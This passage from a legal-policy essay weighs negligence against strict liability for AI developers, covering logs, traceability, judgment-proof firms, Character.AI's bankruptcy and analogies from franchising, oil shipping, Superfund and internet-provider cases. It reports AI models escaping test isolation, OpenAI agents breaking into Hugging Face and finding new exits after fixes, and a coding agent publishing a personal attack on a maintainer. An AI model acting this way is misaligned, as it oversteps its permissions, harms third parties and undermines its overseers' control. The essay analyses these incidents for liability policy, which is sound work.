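Negligent supervision seems the most straightforward claim. Anthropic believes that its incidents would not have occurred if the test environments had been isolated as intended. But an outside partner had built those environments, so the companies might dispute which of them was careless. A similar dispute arises in animal law when a dog escapes from a boarding kennel, and possession is important there. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, also reported unauthorised actions by Mythos 5 in its own tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) notes that the model was deliberately given internet access in those tests, so the institute's position seems closer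 to that of someone who borrows a dog and lets it off the lead.

An old rule about straying livestock may fit a break-in even better. If cattle wander onto a neighbour's land and damage the crops, their owner is traditionally strictly liable, even if the animals are gentle and have never strayed before. In much of the American West, legislatures reversed this rule and left farmers to fence the cattle out. AI companies could ask for similar treatment by arguing that other businesses should improve their computer security. A law group suing OpenAI objects to that idea. *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* (Lotz, 2026) reports the group's complaint that OpenAI unfairly makes others bear the cost of its unsafe decisions.

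The group, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, sued in California on 29 September. It is seeking an injunction against further break-ins under the state's unfair competition law. Because the group alleges that OpenAI's staff caused the intrusion with "actual knowledge or in willful blindness", the late-May observation could become important evidence. OpenAI says the suit has no merit (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*).

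Hugging Face might have trouble recovering much under tort law. The American animal rules cover physical harm, meaning injury to people and damage to property, and someone who has lost only money can usually recover little under negligence law. The break-in mostly exposed data and took up the company's time. A similar intrusion at a hospital could injure patients, and the choice of rule would then matter much more.

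### Is running a powerful model like blasting?

A court could impose strict liability, as the wild-animal rule does, without mentioning animals. Weil, in *Your AI Breaks It?*, compares a neighbour who keeps a pet tiger with one who keeps dynamite. Both are strictly liable, and Weil would apply the same rule to the development of the most advanced AI. Henson (2024), in *I Am Become Death, the Destroyer of Worlds*, also argues for strict liability, because AI's creators admit they don't know what it can do. The Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) offers legislators a model bill for the most serious harms.

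Under the Restatement (Third), an activity is abnormally dangerous if it is not in common usage and creates a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm even when everybody takes reasonable care. Weil thinks developing frontier models is plainly uncommon because it needs enormous computing power. Ramakrishnan expects dangerous capabilities to spread to many more companies, which would weaken Weil's argument and could remove the legal case for strict liability as dangerous models become widespread.

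Porcaro (2026), in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way*, applies strict liability to the Hugging Face break-in. He argues that under strict liability, judges would not have to interpret cutting-edge research to decide what reasonable care means. He concedes that the rule has traditionally covered physical harm, so judges or legislators would have to extend it to stolen data.

Ramakrishnan doubts that courts could make the necessary distinctions between models. One model might be able to attack a power grid without human help, another might find flaws in sophisticated software, and a third only in simple programs. These models differ in how much risk they create, and he thinks judges would weigh that risk against the benefits, as they already do in negligence cases.

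Ramakrishnan also objects that a developer would pay for all the harm its model does but could not charge for all the good. Weil answers that governments should subsidise beneficial AI development. Ramakrishnan replies that a general subsidy would not remove the developer's incentive to block useful answers that somebody might misuse. To do that, the subsidy would have to reward particular answers in particular circumstances, which no government is likely to manage.

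Their sharpest disagreement, described earlier, is over whether a developer can be found negligent just for releasing a model. Economists often illustrate the issue with a truck driver who takes a longer route because it is prettier. He puts more pedestrians at risk, but hardly any judge would let a jury find the detour negligent. Strict liability would make him weigh the view against the extra danger. Weil thinks negligence law would similarly fail to cover the decision to release an AI model.

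Ramakrishnan replies that society accepts scenic detours but has not accepted the release of AI systems whose dangers nobody can control. He cites *Lance v. Wyeth* (2014), in which Pennsylvania's highest court held that a drug company breaches its duty if it markets a drug it knows or should know is too harmful for anyone to use. I think he is right that negligence law can cover the decision to release a system. But liability in that case depends on what the company knew or should have known, so his answer gives developers a reason to test only if courts will blame them for what they failed to discover. Under Weil's rule, a developer would gain nothing by staying ignorant of the danger.

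The test break-ins don't fit either side's argument neatly, because nobody had released anything to the victims. Some of Ramakrishnan's objections are weaker here, since the developer still possessed the dangerous thing and strict liability for a test would not stop ordinary users from getting useful answers. But the Restatement requires that an activity be dangerous even with reasonable care, and the tests don't meet that requirement if proper isolation would have prevented the break-ins. OpenAI's case may come closer to meeting it, since its agents found new ways out after it had repaired the system they first exploited.

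Applying strict liability only to tests could also backfire. Developers run these tests to learn what a model can do before the public gets it. If a developer were liable for every accident during testing, but liable for harm after release only when the decision to release was careless, it might test less and release the model sooner.

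## Harms that cannot be traced or paid for

None of the four rules helps a victim who never learns which developer to sue, as might have happened to Hugging Face. Even if the victim identifies the developer, it may be unable to pay. Because a developer can foresee both outcomes, each reduces its incentive to prevent harm.

### Which AI did it?

In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) imagine someone who lets an AI agent speed up a slow home internet connection. The agent makes seventeen copies of itself. Some consult another company's model, while a group of cheap open-weight agents surveys nearby networks. Three months later the FBI calls, because the house has been getting online through a defence contractor's network. By then the open-weight agents no longer exist, and nobody admits to running the agent that approved the connection.

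Arbel and colleagues compare linking each AI action to a responsible person with the rules that require banks to identify their customers. They propose that AI agents act through a new kind of company owned by identifiable people. The company's digital certificate would accompany everything the agents do in its name. This might work well for honest businesses, but a criminal running a downloaded model would have no reason to use a certificate.

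Logs can also connect an action to a person. *Acting with AI* treats the record of what a user and an agent did together as the main evidence in such cases, and would make keeping that record part of a developer's duty of care. One of its examples is a coding agent that published a personal attack on a software maintainer in February 2026 after the maintainer rejected its code. The person running the agent had reportedly given it few instructions and did not read the post before it appeared. In a case like that, the fullest log may be on the operator's own computer, so the victim can't use it until somebody finds the operator.

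### Hosting a model or publishing it

In the earlier cyberattack example, Ramakrishnan argued that a developer has an incentive to publish its model because published copies leave no logs, and that negligence liability counters this incentive better than strict liability does.

Some invented figures can test the claim. Suppose hosting and monitoring a model costs $1m and leaves a 2% chance of a $100m attack, which victims could trace to the developer 90% of the time. Publishing the model costs nothing and leaves a 4% chance of the same attack, which victims could trace only 30% of the time. Under strict liability, the developer expects to spend $2.8m if it hosts the model and $1.2m if it publishes. Under negligence, a developer that hosts the model and monitors it carefully owes no damages, so hosting costs $1m. Publishing has an expected cost of $1.2m if juries always find it careless.

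Ramakrishnan is therefore narrowly right on these figures. Hosting is cheaper under negligence only if juries would blame the publisher in more than 83% of the cases that victims trace, which is a lot to expect. Ramakrishnan himself thinks that publishing a model with hacking skills might often benefit society once such models are common, because it could help defenders more than attackers.

Under negligence, a victim must prove that more careful conduct, such as an extra safety test, would have prevented the harm. The figures also leave out this burden. Weil considers it a strong reason to prefer strict liability, since nobody can trace the cause through the inner workings of a model.

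Ramakrishnan replies that courts often relax this requirement, as in the case of the missing crewman. He also cites *Zuchowicz v. United States* (1998), in which Judge Guido Calabresi reasoned that if an act is negligent because it makes a certain kind of accident more likely, and that kind of accident happens, a jury may infer that the negligence caused it. Under strict liability the victim doesn't have to prove carelessness, so a judge may have less reason to relax the requirement. Ramakrishnan admits that it is speculative whether judges would then dismiss more claims.

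This generosity helps most when the victim already suspects a particular developer. If instead any of five published models could have written a computer worm, a court might look to *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), a California case about DES, a drug that doctors gave to pregnant women. Some of their daughters developed cancer years later and could not discover which manufacturer's pills their mothers had taken. The court let them recover from each manufacturer in proportion to its market share, unless the manufacturer could prove that it had not made the pills in question.

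Applying market-share liability to AI would make logs valuable to a developer, because they could show that its model had not written the worm. But AI models differ in their abilities and safeguards, unlike DES, which was the same drug whichever company made it. Market shares would also be hard to calculate, because nobody knows how many copies of a published model are in use.

### Other ways to have no record

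A developer can keep its model's parameters secret and still have no record of a harmful conversation.

Under a zero data retention contract, the victim can usually find out whose model was involved. A bank's customer knows which bank's assistant gave the bad advice, and the bank knows where it bought the model. But there may be no record of the conversation. If the bank kept a copy, the customer can demand it in a lawsuit. If neither company kept one, the case may depend on the customer's memory or a few screenshots.

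Harms are harder to trace when the model runs on a phone or laptop, because the text doesn't have to leave the device. If a scammer writes his emails this way, the only record of this may be on his own laptop, which the police can't examine until they find him.

Short deletion periods matter most for harms that take time to appear. If OpenAI had applied its usual 30-day limit for API abuse logs to the Tumbler Ridge killer's chats, with no exception for flagged accounts, it would have deleted them long before the attack.

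There are good reasons for all these arrangements. People tell chatbots about their illnesses and debts, and a thief can't steal a conversation the company has deleted. EU data protection law bars companies from keeping personal data longer than necessary. A model on a phone works without a connection and saves the developer the cost of running servers. Published models help outside researchers and save other companies money. According to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026), which relays reporting by 404 Media, Character.AI's chief executive said the company had cut costs partly by adapting open-weight models instead of building its own.

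There seems to be no public evidence that fear of liability drove any of these choices. The ordinary motives are enough to explain them, and Anthropic's 30-day retention requirement is evidence against it. But the lack of public evidence doesn't prove much, because a lawyer's advice to keep less data would normally be confidential. Better evidence would be a company that shortened its retention period soon after losing a case, with no new privacy concern to explain the change.

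Liability could also subtly affect how long a company keeps its logs. When a product team proposes deleting them sooner to protect privacy, the company's lawyers may see little reason to object unless they expect to need the logs for its defence, as OpenAI did in *Raine*.

### When the damages exceed the company's assets

A company is judgment-proof if it cannot pay the full damages a court might award. It cannot lose more than it owns, so it has no financial reason to worry about the part of a judgment it could not pay (Shavell, *The Judgment Proof Problem*, 1986).

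In the worked example, $1m of monitoring halves a 4% chance of $100m of harm. Suppose the developer has only $30m.

| Liability rule | Cost without monitoring | Cost with monitoring | Cheaper for the developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict liability; victims trace every harm | $1.2m | $1.6m | Not monitoring |
| Negligence, with monitoring as the standard of care; victims trace every harm | $1.2m | $1m | Monitoring |
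| Negligence, with monitoring as the standard of care; victims trace 40% of harms without monitoring | $0.48m | $1m | Not monitoring |

Strict liability worked well in this example when the developer could pay for all the harm. Now that it cannot, monitoring reduces its expected damages by only $0.6m, from $1.2m to $0.6m, which is less than the $1m that monitoring costs. Under negligence, monitoring removes the whole $1.2m, because a careful developer owes nothing. Monitoring therefore saves the developer money under strict liability only if it has more than $50m, compared with $25m under negligence.

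The third row combines the two problems. If victims can trace only 40% of harms to a developer that keeps no logs, negligence liability doesn't make monitoring worthwhile either, unless the developer has more than $62.5m. Liability therefore has the least influence on small developers whose models do untraceable harm.

Large developers can be judgment-proof too if the harm is big enough. Ramakrishnan imagines a developer with less than a trillion dollars that can release a model in two ways. Each has a 1% chance of causing a disaster, but one disaster would do $1 trillion of damage and the other $5 trillion. The more dangerous release is also more profitable. Under strict liability, the developer has no reason to choose the safer release, because it would lose everything in either disaster. Under negligence, it has some reason, because a jury might excuse a developer that had taken more care.

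He gives a second, more detailed example, in which a developer worth $5bn faces a 2% chance of causing $200bn of harm and can buy one of three safety programmes. The costs below follow from his figures.

| Safety programme | Remaining risk | Developer's cost under strict liability | Society's cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic, $10m | 1% | $60m | $2.01bn |
| Advanced, $50m | 0.5% | $75m | $1.05bn |
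| Comprehensive, $200m | 0.1% | $205m | $0.4bn |

Under strict liability the developer picks the basic programme, although the comprehensive one is far better for society. Ramakrishnan thinks that negligence would give the developer a significant incentive to adopt either of the better programmes. The argument holds for the advanced programme. If courts accepted that programme as reasonable care, the developer would spend $50m on it instead of $60m on the basic programme plus expected damages.

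But the comprehensive programme costs $200m, and a developer with no safety programme would expect to lose only $100m. No rule that relies on damages alone could make the comprehensive programme worthwhile for a developer that cared only about money.

Ramakrishnan argues that under negligence, a company's chief lawyer can tell the other executives that good testing and safeguards offer some protection against ruin. The lawyer can't make that argument under strict liability, so he expects lawyers and compliance staff to lose influence to people who may be less sensitive to the risks.

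### Character.AI's bankruptcy

Character Technologies, the company that Megan Garcia sued over her son's death, filed for bankruptcy in Delaware on 12 October 2026. It had between $50m and $100m in assets, according to Egypt Independent's *Character.ai files for bankruptcy following lawsuits alleging ties to teen suicides* (2026), and more than $50m in debts, according to Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney*. In the worked example, strict liability stops rewarding monitoring when a developer is about that size.

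The company's bankruptcy cannot be attributed to lawsuits alone. CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* (2026) reported that its chief executive blamed "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds", and the operational problems were severe. Bot Mutiny relays figures showing that the company spent $56.1m on computing in the first eight months of 2026, about $7m a month, while its revenue had never exceeded $5.3m in any month. It had also settled five families' cases, including Garcia's, earlier in the year.

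When a company files for bankruptcy, anyone with an unsettled claim against it has to deal with the bankruptcy court. An article from the Delaware Bar Foundation explains that an "automatic stay" halts creditors' efforts to collect, and that a reorganisation plan can bind creditors who voted against it. The stay also stops most lawsuits against the company. The U.S. Bankruptcy Court for the Northern District of Illinois refused to let people with injury and death claims against a nursing home operator continue their suits, although it encouraged the operator and its insurer to explore settlements. Victims without collateral also generally rank behind secured lenders and the costs of the bankruptcy.

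Meanwhile, the company is selling its business and, according to its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026), wants to sell its assets "free and clear" of claims, as far as the law allows. A family whose child was harmed in 2025 would then usually have to seek compensation from the proceeds of the sale, not from the new owner.

The proceeds may not pay for much of the harm. *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) reports winning bids of over $32m for the platform and $20m from Disney, which would get a licence to some of the company's intellectual property and "certain Company claims". Only $24.7m of the platform bid is cash, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). The sales still need approval at a hearing on 7 and 8 December.

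The sale could also affect the evidence. Users' chat histories will move to the buyer with the platform, but the accounts and data of users under 18 will not. This is a sensible way to protect children's privacy, but it leaves the conversations most likely to matter in a suit like Garcia's with a company that has sold its business. Lawyers for other families may need a court order to have them preserved.

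What a failed company knew about a defect can expose its buyer to lawsuits. In 2016, a federal appeals court let owners of cars with faulty ignition switches sue the new General Motors, although it had bought the old company's business free and clear of claims. The old company knew or should have known about the fault and had not notified the owners before the sale. A buyer of an AI company might therefore want to know what the company's safety logs contain before bidding.

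### Insurance

Insurance may be a claimant's best chance of being paid when a company fails. In the Archdiocese of Baltimore's bankruptcy, the U.S. Bankruptcy Court for the District of Maryland noted that the archdiocese's insurance policies were part of its bankruptcy estate and might be available to pay covered claims.

An insurer can also give a developer a reason to monitor. Suppose an insurer covers the whole $100m in the worked example under strict liability, and charges a premium equal to the claims it expects. If it can check whether the developer monitors, it will charge $2m to one that does and $4m to one that doesn't. Monitoring then saves the developer $2m in premiums and costs $1m. If the insurer can't check, it has to charge every developer the same premium, and monitoring saves the developer nothing.

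However, a developer with $30m would rather not buy the policy. It expects to lose only $1.2m without insurance, while insurance and monitoring together would cost $3m. Shavell reached the same general conclusion in a 1986 article, that companies with few assets have too little reason to insure.

Many insurers are wary of AI. Verisk, which writes standard policy forms for much of the US insurance industry, introduced optional exclusions that let insurers remove injuries caused by generative AI from a business's general liability policy. These took effect in January 2026. The *Financial Times* reported in November 2025 that AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley had asked US regulators to let them offer policies with AI exclusions, although AIG said it had no plans to use them at that time. A month earlier, the newspaper reported that OpenAI had obtained up to $300m of cover for new AI risks.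 One of its sources disputed the figure, but all agreed that the cover was far too small to pay a series of multibillion-dollar claims.

Some specialist insurers cover AI, but they tend to ask for evidence of how it performs. Armilla, which arranges policies through insurers at Lloyd's of London, assesses a model first and covers losses if it later performs worse than expected. Such a shortfall is hard to establish unless somebody has been measuring the model's performance. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, an American start-up, links its insurance to an audit against its own standard, which calls for regular testing and logs of what the AI did. These policies are aimed largely at businesses that build or use AI agents for particular tasks, so the resulting logs will often belong to the deployer rather than the developer of the underlying model.

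## How other industries responded to liability for control or knowledge

Restaurant chains, oil companies and internet providers have dealt for decades with rules that tie liability to control or knowledge. Their responses give some idea of what AI developers might do, although none of these businesses sold anything quite like a model running on the seller's own servers.

### Franchisors that inspect the food but not the staff

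A franchisor such as Arby's or Domino's licenses its name and methods to the owner of a local restaurant, the franchisee. The franchisor has to supervise the restaurant to some extent, because a company that lets others use its trademark without checking quality can lose the trademark. But under the control test for employer liability, this supervision can make the franchisor look like an employer.

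The Supreme Court of Wisconsin tried to solve this problem in *Kerl v. Dennis Rasmussen, Inc.* (2004). Harvey Pierce, a jail inmate on work release, walked off the job at an Arby's in Madison, crossed the street and shot his former girlfriend, Robin Kerl, and her fiancé, David Jones. Jones died and Kerl was permanently disabled. Kerl and the estate of Jones argued that the restaurant's owner had supervised Pierce carelessly and that Arby's was vicariously liable for that carelessness.

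Arby's required the franchisee to follow its manual, buy from approved suppliers and admit its inspectors, and it could end the licence if the franchisee didn't correct a breach within ten days. The court held that these powers were not enough to make Arby's vicariously liable. It reasoned that if ordinary brand standards counted as control, franchisors would almost always be liable for their franchisees' torts. It also doubted that liability would do much for safety, since a distant company that doesn't manage the staff from day to day is badly placed to prevent their mistakes. It decided that a franchisor is vicariously liable only if it controls, or has the right to control, the daily operation of the "specific aspect" of the business that caused the harm. For Kerl's claim, that aspect was the supervision of employees, which Arby's left to the franchisee.

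Franchisors can still be held liable under this test. The court discussed an Oregon case in which a customer bit into a sapphire in a Big Mac. An appeals court let the claim against McDonald's go to trial because the company had imposed precise methods for preparing food.

The Supreme Court of California reached a similar result in 2014, by four votes to three, in *Patterson v. Domino's Pizza*. A young employee of a franchised shop alleged that an assistant manager had sexually harassed her. Domino's inspected the shop's food, packaging, uniforms and cleanliness, but had no procedure for monitoring harassment complaints from franchisees' employees. Her father had to use a phone line for customers' complaints about their meals. The majority treated the missing procedure as one sign that Domino's was not in control. A Domino's representative had told the shop's owner to "get rid of this guy",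 meaning the assistant manager. The majority read this as advice the owner was free to ignore, though he had testified that the same representative strongly hinted at trouble if he did not fire a different employee. Justice Werdegar, dissenting, would have let a jury decide.

The majority added that a franchisor with general control over a workplace can't escape liability just by having no harassment policy. Even so, staying out of the matter helped Domino's win, and lawyers who read the opinion will notice that. Emerson (2022), in *Franchisors in a Jam*, observes that franchisors "tread lightly" when they set up oversight procedures, to avoid taking control of daily operations. This is consistent with an incentive to stay uninvolved, but it doesn't show how many franchisors have dropped a useful safety check because of it.

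If courts applied the Wisconsin test to AI, a developer could set rules for a bank that uses its model, inspect the bank's compliance and cut off its access, without becoming responsible for everything the bank did. This would remove much of the control effect for harms caused by the bank's own staff.

The test would protect a developer far less if the model's answers caused the harm, because a developer that hosts a model controls how it answers, much as McDonald's controlled how its franchisees made a Big Mac. The court's doubt about safety also applies less to developers. Arby's would have needed a manager in every restaurant, whereas a developer can correct its model everywhere with one update. The AI case is more worrying in another respect, because trademark law pushes franchisors to keep inspecting, but many deployers sell under their own names. A developer that feared looking like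 an employer could therefore reduce its oversight further than Arby's could.

### Giving dangerous work to a company with less to lose

A company can also reduce its control by hiring a contractor to do the risky work. This is most tempting when the harm appears late. A worker who handles a toxic chemical today may fall ill in twenty years, and by then a small contractor may have closed.

In *Liability and Large-Scale, Long-term Hazards*, Ringleb and Wiggins (1990) used regression analysis to study small firms entering the US economy between 1967 and 1980. They linked a change in liability rules in the early 1970s to the rate at which small corporations entered risky sectors, and concluded that the incentive to evade liability had increased the number of small corporations in the US economy by roughly 20%.

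That effect is startlingly large, and later work gives some reason to doubt it. *Accidents Waiting to Happen* compared toxic releases across states and over time as their hazardous waste laws changed. It found that small firms may have specialised in riskier processes because they were partly sheltered from liability, but that their number had not necessarily grown. After allowing for the possibility that pollution influences which laws a state adopts, it also found that strict liability made releases less frequent and less severe. Strict liability can therefore work fairly well overall even if some firms evade it.

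Oil companies seem to have done the opposite of what Ringleb and Wiggins would predict. After the *Exxon Valdez* spilled 11 million gallons of crude off Alaska in 1989, Congress passed the Oil Pollution Act of 1990, which raised federal liability and let states impose their own. Twenty of the 23 coastal states set no limit on that liability. Industry groups predicted that the big oil companies would stop running tankers in US waters and leave the work to poorly funded owners of old ships.

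Brooks (2002), in *Liability and Organizational Choice*, tested this prediction with government records of domestic shipments from 1982 to 1996. The sample covered roughly the 20 largest oil companies. Their share of domestic crude shipments stayed between 27% and 29% until 1989, then jumped to 62.2% in 1990 and reached about 67% by 1992. In 1990 they carried 109.5 million tons, up from 52.4 million the year before, although total shipments fell.

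A numerical example from the same article shows why greater liability can discourage outsourcing. A shipment is worth 100 if it arrives and nothing if it spills, and a spill causes 1,000 in damage. Careful shipping costs 10 and leaves a 1% risk of a spill, while careless shipping costs 2 and leaves a 2% risk. An oil company can pay for a spill in full, so it is careful. An independent carrier has only 500 to lose, so it is careless.

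If the oil company never has to cover the shortfall, the two companies together expect to make 86 by using the carrier and 79 by using the oil company's ships. If there is more than a 70% chance that the oil company will have to cover it, using its own ships is better. If the damage from a spill doubles to 2,000, that threshold falls to about 57%. This result depends on the oil company facing some risk of having to pay. If the carrier's victims could never collect from it, doubling the damage would raise the gain from outsourcing from 7 to 17.

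The oil companies had reason to worry about liability. Some states made cargo owners liable as well as shipowners, and a court could find that an oil company had controlled its contractor. Brooks mentions a Washington case in which the evidence that Standard Oil controlled a contractor consisted largely of the safety manuals it had given that contractor. A company that wants to avoid looking like an employer therefore has a reason to give less safety advice.

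It is hard to credit the Act with the whole change, because Congress did not pass it until August 1990 and the figure for that full year had already more than doubled. Companies may have anticipated the law, or the Alaskan disaster alone may have frightened them.

Many oil companies also tried to protect their assets by moving their US shipping into separate subsidiaries, often with unrelated names. Exxon's became Sea-River, although Exxon denied that it was trying to avoid liability. Texaco took its name off its 31 tankers. *Evading Corporate Responsibilities* found that shipping firms worldwide increasingly put each ship in its own subsidiary and registered ships under flags of convenience. Its tests indicate that evading responsibility was a dominant motive. A company can evidently take closer control of a risky activity while still trying to shield most of its assets from victims' claims.

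### Parent companies and toxic waste

The strongest evidence comes from a change in the rules for parent companies. The federal Superfund law makes the "operator" of a toxic site pay to clean it up. If a subsidiary ran the site and couldn't afford the cleanup, the government often tried to make its parent pay. Until 1998, whether the parent was liable as an operator depended on which federal appeals court covered the site's location (Akey and Appel 2020, *The Limits of Limited Liability*).

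| Test before 1998 | When the parent paid as an operator | Share of plants |
|---|---|---|
| Ability to control | It had the power to control the subsidiary, even if it didn't use it | 28.5% |
| Actual control | The subsidiary did not act independently, for example because the parent joined in running it | 22% |
| Veil-piercing | Somebody had abused the corporate form, for example to commit fraud | 49.5% |

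In *United States v. Bestfoods* (1998), the Supreme Court rejected both control tests. A parent company is now liable as an operator only if it ran the polluting facility itself. It can appoint the subsidiary's directors, approve its budget and monitor its performance without becoming liable.

The decision gave parent companies much more protection in about half the country and changed little elsewhere. Akey and Appel compared plants in the two areas from 1994 to 2003, allowing for differences between parents and between chemicals. Their sample included 6,953 parent companies with an average of 2.8 plants each. In the five years after the decision, plants in the affected areas released 5–9% more toxic waste into the ground than the others and made 15–17% fewer changes to their production processes to reduce pollution.

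Greater output does not explain the increase, because neither production nor employment changed detectably. The extra pollution came mainly from subsidiaries in weaker financial health, where a parent's liability would matter most. The plants report their own emissions, so the figures contain errors, but companies face penalties for false reports, not for high emissions. The Strategic Management Society article *New Study Suggests Major Chemical Corporations Hide Most Polluting Activities in Subsidiaries* reports 39% more toxic emissions for each extra layer of subsidiaries, a much larger figure. This is only a correlation, and companies with dirtier factories may create more layers.

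After *Bestfoods*, a parent company no longer had to fear that monitoring its subsidiary would make it liable, but pollution still rose. The ruling had also removed part of the parent's reason to prevent harm. Plants cut back on changes such as modifying equipment, but not detectably on improving operating practices, a category that includes record keeping. Protecting a company that monitors will not necessarily lead it to spend money fixing the problems it finds.

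The old ability-to-control test gave parent companies better incentives because it counted control they had but did not use. Counting an unused right to control would encourage AI developers to monitor for the same reason.

An AI developer would find it harder than a chemical company to outsource its most dangerous work, because training a frontier model requires enormous computing power that a small contractor with few assets can't afford. Deployment is much easier to outsource. A thinly funded start-up could build a companion app on a large developer's model and face most of the lawsuits. If courts never held the developer liable for damages the start-up couldn't pay, the developer would be in the same position as the oil company that ran no risk of covering the shortfall. If courts often did, the developer would have a reason to inspect the app or run the service itself.

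But outsourcing hides less from the developer when the model stays on the developer's servers. A tanker captain can hide a bad repair from the company that owns the cargo, but the start-up's traffic still passes through the developer's system, so the developer can check it unless it has agreed not to. The pollution figures of 5–9% are also averages over thousands of plants. There are only a few frontier developers, each with its own finances and reputation, so these averages are of little use in predicting what any one of them would do.

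### A bulletin board that tried to keep order

Online services faced the problem of control most directly in *Stratton Oakmont v. Prodigy* (1995). An anonymous user of Prodigy, an early online service, wrote on a bulletin board about money that the brokerage Stratton Oakmont had committed fraud, and the brokerage sued Prodigy for libel.

Under American libel law, a publisher such as a newspaper is responsible for what it prints, while a distributor such as a bookshop is liable only if it knew or had reason to know of the libel. In 1991 a federal judge treated the online service CompuServe as a distributor because it had not reviewed the newsletter that caused the complaint. Its rival Prodigy promoted itself as a family service, published rules for users, ran software that screened for offensive words, and appointed "board leaders" who could delete messages. A New York trial judge held that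 this made Prodigy a publisher, even though users posted about 60,000 messages a day and nobody could read them all. The ruling left Prodigy more exposed to liability than it would have been without rules or screening.

Congress reversed this result in 1996 with Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act. Under it, a court may not treat an online service as the publisher of information that someone else provided, and a service is not liable for removing, in good faith, material it considers objectionable. The committee that settled the final text wrote that one purpose was to overrule the Prodigy decision.

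Section 230 removed the legal penalty for moderating but did not require services to moderate. In *Zeran v. America Online* (1997), somebody posted fake advertisements for T-shirts that joked about the Oklahoma City bombing and listed Kenneth Zeran's phone number. Zeran received threatening calls and complained to America Online. A federal appeals court held that the company was immune even after his warning, partly because liability based on notice would discourage services from screening content. In the earlier formula, L is then close to zero whether or not the service monitors. Preventing a libel doesn't reduce the service's legal costs, so it will moderate only for other reasons, such as keeping its users and advertisers.

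Prodigy's position was very close to that of an AI developer whose safety work becomes evidence of control, but the remedy, Section 230, doesn't transfer as easily. It protects a service from liability for other people's words, and a plaintiff can argue that a chatbot composes its own. Prodigy also had a good excuse for not checking every message, because it received 60,000 a day. AI classifiers can now check that many without difficulty, and a court would probably expect more from a company that builds them.

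### Copyright and the right to supervise

Copyright law has a form of vicarious liability that doesn't depend on an employment relationship. A company is liable for somebody else's infringement if it has the right and ability to supervise the infringing activity and a direct financial interest in it, even if it doesn't know about the infringement. In a leading case from 1963, a chain of department stores let a separate business sell records in its shops and took a share of the sales. The records were bootlegs, and the court held the chain liable.

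Vicarious liability seems to encourage supervision, because a company that profits from an activity can't protect itself by ignoring it. But the company can sometimes give up its ability to supervise. Napster, a service for swapping music files, kept a central index of what its users offered. In 2001 a federal appeals court held that Napster had to use its power to police them as fully as its system's design allowed.

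Grokster and StreamCast, which succeeded Napster, had no central index like Napster's. In 2004 the Ninth Circuit held that they were not vicariously liable, since they had no practical way to supervise their users. Decentralised networks also save money on servers, so the design alone does not prove that the companies wanted to avoid control. There is stronger evidence against StreamCast, which blocked the internet addresses of outsiders that it believed were trying to monitor infringement on its network. The Supreme Court ruled against both companies in 2005 on a different theory, that they had encouraged infringement. It treated their failure to develop filters as further evidence of their intent.

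An AI developer that built a service it could not monitor would be following much the same strategy as the file-sharing companies in Grokster. That ruling suggests that a court may eventually find another way to hold such a developer liable, but it relied on evidence that the companies had promoted their software for infringement. A developer that gave privacy as its reason for not monitoring, and didn't market its service to criminals, would be much harder to hold liable.

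### Cox and the unread warnings

Lower courts had long based contributory infringement, a separate theory of liability, largely on knowledge, which gave internet providers a reason to avoid reading complaints. Cox Communications, a large American provider, received notices about its customers' piracy from Rightscorp, an agent for the music publisher BMG. The notices included offers to settle for money, which Cox asked Rightscorp to remove. When Rightscorp refused, Cox set its system to delete the notices unread. In 2018 a federal appeals court ruled that to hold Cox liable, BMG had to prove actual knowledge or willful blindness, not just carelessness.

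Cox's response resembles the reluctance to investigate that Ramakrishnan expects of AI developers, except that Cox received its information without having to look for it. Cox may have sincerely objected to the settlement offers, but deleting the notices also left its staff knowing less about which customers were infringing.

Sony and other music companies then brought a larger case against Cox. Harness IP's *The Supreme Court Narrows Contributory Copyright Liability for ISPs* (2026) describes their evidence, more than 163,000 notices from the monitoring firm MarkMonitor. They argued that Cox kept repeat infringers online for their subscription fees while cutting off customers who didn't pay. A jury found Cox liable for both contributory and vicarious infringement and awarded $1 billion.

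The appeals court rejected vicarious liability because Cox charged its customers the same monthly fee whether or not they infringed, so it had no direct financial interest in the piracy. The court upheld the contributory finding and ordered a new decision on damages, according to the Stanford Copyright and Fair Use Center's summary of *Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment*. The contributory finding was later overturned as well.

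On 25 March 2026, the Supreme Court reversed the contributory finding too. A provider is now liable for contributory infringement only if it intended its service to be used for infringement. According to Morrison Foerster's *Supreme Court Narrows Internet Service Providers’ Potential Liability for Contributory Copyright Infringement*, a plaintiff can prove this intent by showing that the provider induced the infringement or sold a service tailored to it. All the justices agreed that Cox should win, but AIPLA's *Supreme Court Issues Unanimous Decision in Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music* (2026) notes that Justice Sotomayor would have kept other forms of secondary liability. According to Morgan Lewis' *SCOTUS Limits Contributory Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers* (2026), the ruling upended decades of lower-court decisions that had approved theories of liability based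 on knowledge.

Cox can now read every notice without much fear that knowing about the infringement will make it liable, but it also has less reason to act on the notices. A ruling in the Tumbler Ridge suits that OpenAI had no duty to warn would affect AI developers in much the same way.

Knobbe Martens' *The Supreme Court Reins in ISP Copyright Liability* suggests that the Cox decision could affect generative AI services. The effect is clearest for copyright claims over what users do with a model. The decision does not stop a family from suing a developer for negligence after a death, and a developer is more involved than Cox, which carried its customers' data but did not create it.

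The appeals court's reasoning about fees is also hard to apply to AI. A developer that sells a flat monthly subscription could argue, as Cox did, that it earns nothing extra from a criminal's use. A developer that charges by the token earns more when a criminal uses the model more, although it charges honest customers the same rate.

Acting on a warning was also more expensive for Cox than it usually is for a developer. Cox's main sanction was to cut off a whole household's internet connection because one person in it might have pirated songs, whereas an AI developer can refuse a single request and keep the customer.

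## Legal changes that would make monitoring pay

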